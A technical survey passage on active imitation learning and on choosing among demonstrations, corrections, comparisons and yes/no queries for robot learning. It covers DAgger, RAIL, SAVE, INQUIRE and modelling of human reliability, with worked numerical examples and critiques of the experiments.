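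Many of these methods build on DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011. DAgger counters distribution shift by collecting the expert's actions in states that the learner's own policy reaches. Hanczor (2018), in *Improving Imitation Learning through Efficient Expert Querying*, sets out the steps:

1. The agent runs several trajectories. Early in training, the expert may choose some of the actions, and this share shrinks to zero.
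2. The expert gives the right action for every state in these trajectories.
3. The program adds the labelled states to all the earlier ones.
4. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 1.

The drawback is the amount of labelling. Ten rounds of five trajectories with 200 steps each make 10,000 labels, which would take 8 to 14 hours at three to five seconds per label. Each label also takes longer to provide than one in a demonstration. A person who steers a robot arm for 30 seconds at 20 actions a second supplies 600 labels, but labelling 600 separate states would take at least half an hour.

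Many early labels are also wasted because, as Hanczor points out, an untrained policy visits states that the final policy will rarely reach. He proposes retraining after fewer labels, so that the policy reaches relevant states sooner, and asking for labels only in states where the policy is uncertain.

### Borrowing from ordinary active learning

*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) showed how to choose these states with existing active-learning methods, which were designed for examples that do not depend on the learner's earlier decisions. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) extended the analysis and experiments.

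Suppose a cart has to balance a pole, and the expert pushes right whenever the pole leans beyond a threshold angle. A learner that asks about random angles needs on the order of 100 labels to locate the threshold to within 1 per cent of the range. If it instead always asks about the middle of the range still in doubt, seven questions are enough, because each answer halves that range.

The useful states to ask about are those the expert would visit, but finding them seems to require the expert to do the task, which is the effort that asking is meant to save. If the learner instead chooses from all possible states, it may ask about one where no action would help, such as a bicycle that is already certain to fall.

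Judah and colleagues' algorithm, RAIL, uses a simulator to get around this. In each round, RAIL runs the latest policy in the simulator, an active learner chooses which visited states the expert should label, and RAIL trains a new policy on the labels. The first policy may be useless, but its trajectories start in the same states as the expert's, so the next policy can learn the right first action. That action takes it to the states where the expert would choose a second action, and so on.

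Training runs for $T$ rounds, where $T$ is also the number of steps in a trajectory. If each new policy errs on at most a fraction $e$ of the states the previous policy visited, the policy after $t$ rounds departs from the expert within the first $t$ steps with probability at most $tTe$. After all $T$ rounds, the policy loses at most $eT^3$ compared with the expert.

The table shows roughly how many labels it takes to keep the total loss below $\varepsilon$ in a 10-step task, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. The third row uses Foster and colleagues' later bound for behavioural cloning, which applies under similar assumptions.

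| Method | Labels | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL, favourable case | $T \log_2(T^3/\varepsilon)$ | 100 | 170 |
| Full demonstrations, 2014 comparison | $T^3/\varepsilon$ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Full demonstrations, later bound | $T^2/\varepsilon$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| RAIL, worst case | $T^4/\varepsilon$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The later bound removes much of the advantage that RAIL seemed to have in 2014. Under that bound, with a tolerated loss of 1, full demonstrations need about as many labels as RAIL does in its favourable case. RAIL has a clear advantage only when the policy has to match the expert very closely, because the number of labels RAIL needs then grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

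The favourable case also depends on several assumptions. The expert must always give the same, correct action in a given state, and the policies the learner considers must include the expert's. As the remaining candidate policies become more accurate, the share of states on which they disagree must shrink in proportion. If it doesn't, RAIL can need more labels than full demonstrations. Judah and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could achieve the large reduction in labels without this risk.

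### What the practical version asked

The practical version, RAIL-DA, keeps all its labels and requests one new label per round. It trains five policies on different random samples of the labels, runs them in the simulator, and pools the states they visit. It then scores each state by multiplying how much the policies disagree about it by how common similar states are in the pool, and requests a label for the state with the highest score.

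For example, the five policies might split three to two over a pole that is already falling and four to one over a pole that leans slightly. The entropy of the votes is 0.97 bits for the falling pole and 0.72 bits for the leaning one. If states like the falling pole make up 1 per cent of the pool and states like the leaning pole make up 5 per cent, multiplying entropy by share gives 0.010 and 0.036, so RAIL-DA selects the leaning pole for its query.

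In the cart-pole task, RAIL-DA matched the expert after 30 to 35 questions, while a learner that followed the expert's trajectory needed about 100 labels to come close. In the bicycle task, when the learner chose from all possible states, almost all its questions were about bicycles that had fallen or were bound to fall. In a driving simulation, ignoring how common a state was did little harm, because the learner could learn something from nearly every traffic situation.

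The expert was a program in the control and driving tasks and a pronunciation dictionary in a language task, so the savings are measured in labels rather than human time. A person following a trajectory can label its states much faster than isolated ones, so asking a third as many questions may not reduce the person's work.

### SAVE: measuring where a generalist policy is ignorant

Simulating five policies after every answer is practical for a cart and a pole, but not for a network with billions of parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method for requesting whole demonstrations in batches. It works with generalist policies, large pretrained networks meant for many tasks. Like the policy in PreferenceFlow, these turn random numbers into a sequence of actions in small steps, guided by a learned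 velocity.

To measure uncertainty, SAVE fine-tunes two copies of the policy on the same data in different random orders. Starting from random numbers, it follows the velocities of one copy and checks at each step what velocity the other copy would have predicted from the same point. It then does the same along the other copy's path:

$$u(o) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{2} \sum_{s} \frac{s}{1-s}\, \big\lVert v^1(x^i_s, o) - v^2(x^i_s, o) \big\rVert^2$$

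Here $o$ is what the robot observes, and $x^i_s$ is the unfinished action on copy $i$'s path. The two predicted velocities are $v^1$ and $v^2$, and $N$ is the number of steps. With 10 steps, $s$ runs from 0 to 0.9. The program averages the result over several random starts.

Because of the fraction $s/(1-s)$, a difference at $s = 0.9$ counts 81 times as much as the same difference at $s = 0.1$. Little noise remains late in the process, so a small difference there separates the copies' actions more clearly. Römer and colleagues prove that, with exact velocities and infinitely small steps, the weighted sum equals the KL divergence between the two copies' action distributions. Averaged over pairs of copies, this divergence is an approximate upper limit on the information gain that DemPref's formula would give if the answer were the expert's next actions.

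Comparing the final actions would be simpler, but they can differ when the robot has several valid choices as well as when it is unsure. Suppose demonstrators grip a bowl from the left half the time and from the right half the time, and both copies have learned this perfectly. Two independently drawn actions will go to opposite sides half the time, although another demonstration would teach the robot nothing. The velocity score is close to zero, because both copies would continue any unfinished action in the same way.

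### Choosing the next starting scene

Each task has a pool of possible starting scenes, such as different positions of the bowl. In each round, SAVE does the following:

1. It computes the uncertainty of every scene and averages the scores for each task.
2. It draws a task at random, with a probability proportional to the task's average raised to the power $\tau$.
3. It requests a demonstration from the most uncertain scene in that task that it has not yet chosen in this round.
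4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has five demonstrations, or 10 on the real robot.
5. It retrains both copies on a mixture of old and new demonstrations, so that they don't forget earlier skills.

If three tasks have average scores of 1, 2 and 3, setting $\tau$ to 1 gives them probabilities of 17, 33 and 50 per cent. Setting it to 2 gives 7, 29 and 64 per cent, and setting it to 0 makes the probabilities equal. Tasks are drawn at random because the scores don't change until the copies are retrained. Without the random draw, all 10 requests could go to the same task, even if two demonstrations would have been enough.

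### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table shows average success over the last three rounds of training. Push-T is a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, and LIBERO-Long is a set of 10 long household tasks for a simulated arm. The rule in the middle column picks scenes that look as different as possible from each other.

| Task and policy | Random scenes | Varied scenes | SAVE |
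|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, small policy | 46.3% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| LIBERO-Long, X-VLA | 45.1% | 49.0% | 52.9% |
| LIBERO-Long, FastWAM | 64.8% | 63.9% | 74.8% |

With a third policy on LIBERO-Long, SmolVLA, SAVE needed about half as many demonstrations as random selection to reach the same success rate.

The velocity score accounts for only part of this advantage. Römer and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the copies' final actions, starting both copies from the same random numbers. Success was then 54.3 per cent on Push-T and 70.6 per cent with FastWAM, so the simpler score kept about three fifths of the improvement over random selection.

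Choosing the task also mattered more than choosing the scene. With SmolVLA, choosing tasks by uncertainty raised success by 11.1 percentage points over choosing them evenly, while choosing scenes within each task added 3.4 points over random scenes. The experiment suited choosing tasks by uncertainty, because the researchers had trained the policy on three of the 10 tasks beforehand. The five alternatives they compared did not include a simpler rule, which is to try each task a few times and request more demonstrations for the tasks the policy fails.

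They also tuned $\tau$ by trying values between 0 and 2.5. Random selection has no such setting, and someone collecting demonstrations for a new robot could not realistically repeat the collection for several values.

On a real arm, SmolVLA learned to put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on others, and put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it. After 150 demonstrations, average success, with partial credit for completed steps, was 47 per cent with SAVE and 39 per cent with the best of three other rules. Each evaluation used 30 attempts, so the eight-point difference is equivalent to only two or three successful attempts. SAVE was ahead throughout training, which makes the result somewhat more convincing, but the evidence from simulation is much stronger.

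In all these experiments, SAVE retrieved its demonstrations from an existing collection. Nobody had to recreate a requested scene and then demonstrate the task, so the results don't show how long this would take.

### Confident and wrong

A learner that requests demonstrations only when it is uncertain will not request one for a mistake it makes confidently. Suppose every demonstration of the drawer task began with the drawer open. If the drawer is closed, both copies may push the brick straight into its front panel. Their velocities agree, so the uncertainty is low and SAVE is unlikely to request a demonstration.

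Judah and colleagues saw this failure in Confidence-Based Autonomy, a 2009 method by Chernova and Veloso. The robot runs its policy, stops to ask for an action when its confidence falls below a threshold, and then continues. On the cart-pole task, it learned quickly but became confident and stopped asking before it could balance the pole well. Judah and colleagues tried other ways of setting the threshold and found none that worked across all their tasks.

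SAVE's score is a better guide, but far from perfect. Römer and colleagues measured how well uncertainty predicted which LIBERO-Long tasks would fail, on a scale where 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises and 0 means no relationship. The velocity score reached 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM. The language model's confidence in predicting its own input was almost useless, at 0.10 or below. These figures measure only how well the scores rank tasks, not how likely failure is at a given score, which a robot would need to know to decide when to ask.

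Another test used the score as an alarm while the policy was running. The researchers set the threshold using successful runs, then counted how often the alarm correctly separated failures from successes. They compared it with logpZO, which raises an alarm when the robot's observations look unfamiliar. The published averages imply roughly these results for 100 runs, half of which fail:

| Alarm | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
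|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity score | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar observations (logpZO) | 35 | 15 | 21 |

The velocity score missed more than a third of the failures, in which the robot had been fairly confident. The other alarm missed slightly fewer but interrupted twice as many successful runs, because an unfamiliar object in the background can trigger it without affecting the task. Lowering an alarm's threshold usually catches more of the mistakes the robot makes confidently, but it also leads to more unnecessary questions.

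With four copies instead of two, accuracy on the real robot rose from 73 to 78 per cent. Using four copies added about a quarter of a second to each decision, compared with less than a tenth for two. But more copies can't reveal a mistake they all share.

Another weakness of SAVE, which better scores would not fix, is that it measures uncertainty from the first image of a task. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a scene may look simple at first but involve difficult contact between objects later. The random draw gives some protection because even tasks with low uncertainty occasionally get demonstrations. Human takeovers can catch other mistakes the robot makes when it is confident, because they don't depend on the robot's estimate.

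### The burden on the person who answers

Researchers often justify selective questions by the effort they save, but few of the experiments described here measured that effort. Niu and Gu (2020), in *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, asked five people aged 23 to 25 to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They used a mouse to mark intermediate goals, and a separate policy moved the robot's legs. Each person trained the robot for 100 runs with each of three methods, in a random order:

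- Plain DAgger started every run in the usual way.
- An uncertainty rule started runs from positions where several policies disagreed most.
- A filtering rule started runs normally but discarded some of the person's labels if the robot failed to reach the goal, mainly those from the end of the run.

The uncertainty rule did worse than plain DAgger and needed the most human input. Participants also found it more physically demanding and effortful. The filtering rule performed best and participants rated it the least effortful, even though it did not choose what to ask.

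The result suggests that questions chosen to help the learner can be harder work for the teacher. But the sample was very small, with only five people of similar age. They also marked goals throughout the runs with all three methods, so the study doesn't measure the burden of interruptions. The starting positions may have been harder, or a robot that learned poorly may have frustrated people.

Batching the requests could reduce interruptions. A robot that stops mid-task needs someone on call, while SAVE's 10 requests per round can wait until an operator is free. The operator still has to arrange the objects for each scene.

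### Missing skills and the demonstrator's limits

Demonstrations can teach a skill that the policy lacks completely, because a single demonstration contains the entire sequence of actions. Before Römer and colleagues added the three practice tasks, their policies never succeeded at any LIBERO-Long task. Comparing two failed attempts might show which came closer, but neither attempt would show how to finish the task. The same problem stopped the Atari agents that learned from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge.

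But better questions don't make the demonstrator more skilled. RAIL's guarantee measures loss relative to the expert, and both RAIL and SAVE train the policy to reproduce whatever the expert does. If an operator always uses a grip that sometimes lets a bowl slip, more demonstrations will teach the robot to copy that grip more reliably. The scenes where the robot is unsure may also be the ones the operator finds hardest, so targeted requests could collect worse demonstrations than random ones. Someone comparing attempts can still prefer a better grip that the operator never uses, provided the robot tries it.

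## A fixed order or a free choice of question

Most of the systems described so far use a fixed schedule for the different kinds of human help. A learner could instead decide before every question whether to request a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a yes/no judgement. To do this, it has to measure very different answers on the same scale.

### Every answer as a choice from a set

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* provides such a scale by treating each thing a person does for a robot as a choice from a set of options. People tend to choose the better options, but not always. The probability that someone with reward $r$ chooses option $c^*$ from the set $C$ is

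$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ is the person's reliability. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the best option. With two clips and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Other kinds of help need different sets:

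| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstrates | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the arm during a movement | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off, or doesn't | Off, or no action | Standing still from that moment, or finishing the planned path |

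Suppose a robot is heading for a vase and someone presses its off button. If vases matter to this person, stopping might be worth −1 and carrying on −5, so with $\beta = 1$ they would press the button 98 per cent of the time. If vases don't matter to them, carrying on might be worth 2, and they would press it only 5 per cent of the time. Pressing the button therefore multiplies the odds that vases matter to them by about 21.

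The learner can use answers of different kinds to update the same belief by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each kind if necessary. It can also calculate the expected information gain of any question, as DemPref does for comparisons, and divide that gain by the time the answer takes.

The set of options is often a guess, which is the weak point of this approach. If an operator never moves the arm behind a lamp because the controller can't reach there, a learner that assumes that route was available will infer that the operator dislikes it.

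### How the best kind of question changes

Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup at eight heights, and the person likes one of them best. All eight are equally likely at the start, so the robot lacks 3 bits of information. It can make three kinds of request:

- A demonstration takes 60 seconds. The person's hand is unsteady, so the demonstration shows which pair of heights (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8) contains the right one, but not which of the two it is.
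- A comparison of two heights takes 30 seconds. The person picks the height nearer to their favourite 95 per cent of the time.
- A yes/no judgement on whether one height is the favourite takes 15 seconds. The person is wrong 20 per cent of the time, because they have nothing to compare it with.

| Request | Gain at the start | Bits per minute | Gain after one demonstration | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
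| Demonstration | 2 bits | 2.0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Comparison | 0.71 bits | 1.4 | 0.71 bits | 1.4 |
| Yes/no judgement | 0.13 bits | 0.5 | 0.28 bits | 1.1 |

The robot should request a demonstration first and then a comparison, because a second demonstration would be just as unsteady as the first. But if a demonstration took 90 seconds, it would provide only 1.3 bits per minute, so the robot should start with a comparison.

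*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* also tested a program that could choose freely between demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grids. The program asked for demonstrations first, then comparisons, which is the order that the designers of DemPref and the Atari system had fixed by hand. However, the simulated person never made a mistake, and the scoring slightly favoured demonstrations because the program rated each comparison by its less helpful answer but each demonstration by its average result.

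### INQUIRE: four kinds of question

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, present an algorithm that chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes/no judgements. Like DemPref, it learns the weights of a reward with known features. Each question involves four steps:

1. The program generates random trajectories from the robot's current state.
2. For each kind of request, it finds the question with the largest information gain.
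3. It divides each gain by the logarithm of that kind's cost, and asks the question with the highest result.
4. It refits its sample of possible weights to all the answers so far.

The researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes/no judgement. Taking the logarithm makes these differences much smaller. A demonstration has four times the cost of a yes/no judgement, but needs only 1.9 times the information to be chosen. This ratio also depends on the units. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would lower it to 1.2. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid this problem and give the rate of information per unit of effort.

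Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE with 20 questions per run in four simulated tasks: estimating a list of eight numbers, steering a simple machine to a target position, landing a spacecraft, and placing toppings on a pizza. A program with access to the true reward answered the questions.

When the costs were equal, INQUIRE requested a demonstration first in all three tasks that allowed them, though no one had imposed that order. It then switched to comparisons, with an occasional further demonstration in the landing task. The researchers disabled demonstrations in the number task because one would have given away the answer. There, INQUIRE requested 14 to 18 corrections before it switched to comparisons. With unequal costs, it asked many more yes/no questions, and in the steering task it asked them at the very start.

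The preference for corrections in the number task may partly come from the formula. For each possible correction, it calculates the probability that the corrected trajectory beats the robot's own. If 100 possible corrections are each as good as the robot's own trajectory, each gets a probability of 0.5, so the probabilities add up to 50 instead of 1. If the code follows the printed formula, the gain from a correction isn't strictly comparable with the other gains.

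On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurately than DemPref and than learners limited to one kind of question. It also learned more for a given total cost. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same state, where repeated demonstrations are almost identical.

The comparison with DemPref gives little evidence about free choice, though, because the methods also differed in other ways. The DemPref baseline used three demonstrations and chose its comparisons by volume removal, while INQUIRE typically used one demonstration and chose comparisons by information gain. A fixed order of one demonstration followed by comparisons chosen by information gain would have produced nearly the same questions as INQUIRE in three of the four tasks, but the researchers did not test one. The direct saving from using fewer demonstrations is also small. On INQUIRE's cost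 scale, three demonstrations and 17 comparisons cost 230, while one demonstration and 19 comparisons cost 210.

### A thesis on the same four kinds

In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023), who also worked on INQUIRE, compared three reward models to see how the form of the reward affects the choice of questions. The first learns only how much each feature matters, where a feature might be the share of the pizza that toppings cover. The second also learns the value the person wants, such as half the pizza. The third chooses between a few preset values.

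In the pizza task, the first learner requested mostly demonstrations throughout. The second usually began with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons, as DemPref does. So whether a learner switches from demonstrations to comparisons depends partly on how the designer writes the reward.

The table shows average final scores in the pizza task after 20 questions. The simulated teacher used the same reward model as the learner, and a perfect score is 1.

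| Reward model | Yes/no only | Corrections only | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of features | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Importance and preferred values | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Preset values | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Callaghan also tested learners whose reward model differed from the teacher's. Demonstrations alone did at least as well as free choice in eight of the nine combinations, although some differences were small and each average came from only 10 sessions. Free choice seems to add very little if every question takes the same effort and the demonstrator is perfect. But a real person would find 20 demonstrations much more tiring than 20 comparisons.

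Eleven people then taught two of the learners, which chose 10 questions per task. Both learned the pizza task well. In the landing task, the learner with the simpler reward model mostly began with corrections, switched to comparisons, and got worse as the session went on. Callaghan suggests that people's answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from. The study compared reward models, not question orders, so it can't show whether a fixed order would have done better.

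### When the learner misjudges reliability

Both INQUIRE and the thesis set $\beta$ to 20 for every kind of answer. This is risky because people may be much better at one kind than another. Bıyık notes in *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans* that human demonstrations are unreliable in a surprising number of areas, including driving.

In the cup example, suppose the person's demonstration shows the right pair of heights only 60 per cent of the time. A demonstration then provides 0.4 bits per minute instead of 2.0, so comparisons are best from the start. A robot that still treats demonstrations as perfect will request one anyway, and 40 per cent of the time it will rule out the height the person wants.

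Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating a person's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether clip A or clip B is better by one point. If it assumes $\beta = 10$, a single mistaken answer multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong clip by about 22,000. If it assumes $\beta = 0.1$ for a person who is actually very reliable, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the right clip by only 1.1. Learning is then slow, but 50 correct answers still favour the right clip by about 150 to 1. A designer who is unsure how reliable a person is should therefore choose a low $\beta$.

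The best kind of question can depend on how reliable people are, even when they are equally reliable at every kind. In simulated grids, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information when people were very reliable, but comparisons gave more when they were not. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, and a careless person can easily choose one that reveals little. For a comparison, the learner can pick two trajectories that are worth asking about.

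They also separated two effects of a wrong $\beta$, which can make the learner ask the wrong kind of question or misinterpret the answer. Choosing the wrong questions caused much of the harm when comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations but the learner assumed $\beta = 1$ for both. When demonstrations were the most reliable but the learner overestimated the reliability of every kind of feedback, misinterpreting the answers mattered more.

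Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by giving people a known reward and measuring how well they followed it. Seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the program used four of the rewards to estimate reliability for the fifth. The estimates helped with demonstrations but made no difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. They helped especially when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

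The study was very small, and the researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls. They also left out the time and effort each answer took. They argue that always starting with demonstrations is not good enough, but their main experiments compare free choice under good estimates of reliability with free choice under bad ones, and don't include a fixed order as a baseline. The single number $\beta$ also can't describe every kind of human error. Estimating it helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with those who were too optimistic.

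Free choice also can't make up for a feature missing from the reward. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a test in which 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then 10 comparisons. When DemPref was missing one of the three relevant features, it got worse as it received more comparisons. A learner that chooses questions by information gain has the same problem, because it calculates the gain from an incomplete reward.

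### Six kinds of feedback with neural reward models

These experiments mostly use rewards with a few weights. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback with neural networks in 10 simulated environments, including walking bodies, a robot arm and motorway driving. The six kinds were demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, descriptions, and comparisons of descriptions. A description scores a whole group of similar states and actions, such as "leaning far forward at high speed".

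For each kind of feedback, a program generated 10,000 pieces from the true reward. The researchers trained a reward model on them and then trained a policy on its scores. With correct feedback, policies trained on some kinds matched the expert in three environments. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, while demonstrations did best in Swimmer. No kind did best in every environment, which supports choosing the kind of feedback to suit the task.

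But a person would need far longer to give 10,000 corrections of 50 steps each than 10,000 comparisons, so equal numbers of answers don't mean equal effort. The descriptions also had an unrealistic advantage because the program scored each group with its true average reward, which a person would have to estimate. Metz and colleagues added errors to each kind of feedback in later tests, but they acknowledge that only studies with people can determine realistic error rates. The reward models learned from datasets collected in advance, so the experiments don't test a learner that chooses what to request next.

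### What each design needs from people

A fixed order is much easier to staff. A team can book the robot and a skilled operator for one session, record the demonstrations, and send clips to raters at home the next day. With free choice, any question might be a request for a demonstration, so the operator and the robot have to stay available. INQUIRE accounts for the effort of answering but not the time spent waiting for the next request. Batching requests would reduce that waiting time.

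The theorem behind DemPref doesn't settle whether to fix the order or let the learner choose, because it doesn't address whether a demonstration is worth the effort. That depends on the person and the controls. The evidence from INQUIRE and the grid experiments suggests that, with good controls, one or a few demonstrations followed by comparisons will be close to what free choice would select. Free choice can avoid useless demonstrations when the controls are poor, but only if the learner accounts for the demonstrations' poor quality.

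A short calibration session could provide much of this benefit without the staffing problem. The team would time a few answers of each kind, check them against a known goal, and use the results to decide how many demonstrations to record before switching to comparisons. Free choice during training is more useful when conditions change in ways the team can't plan for, such as when a household robot gets a new teacher who struggles with the controls.
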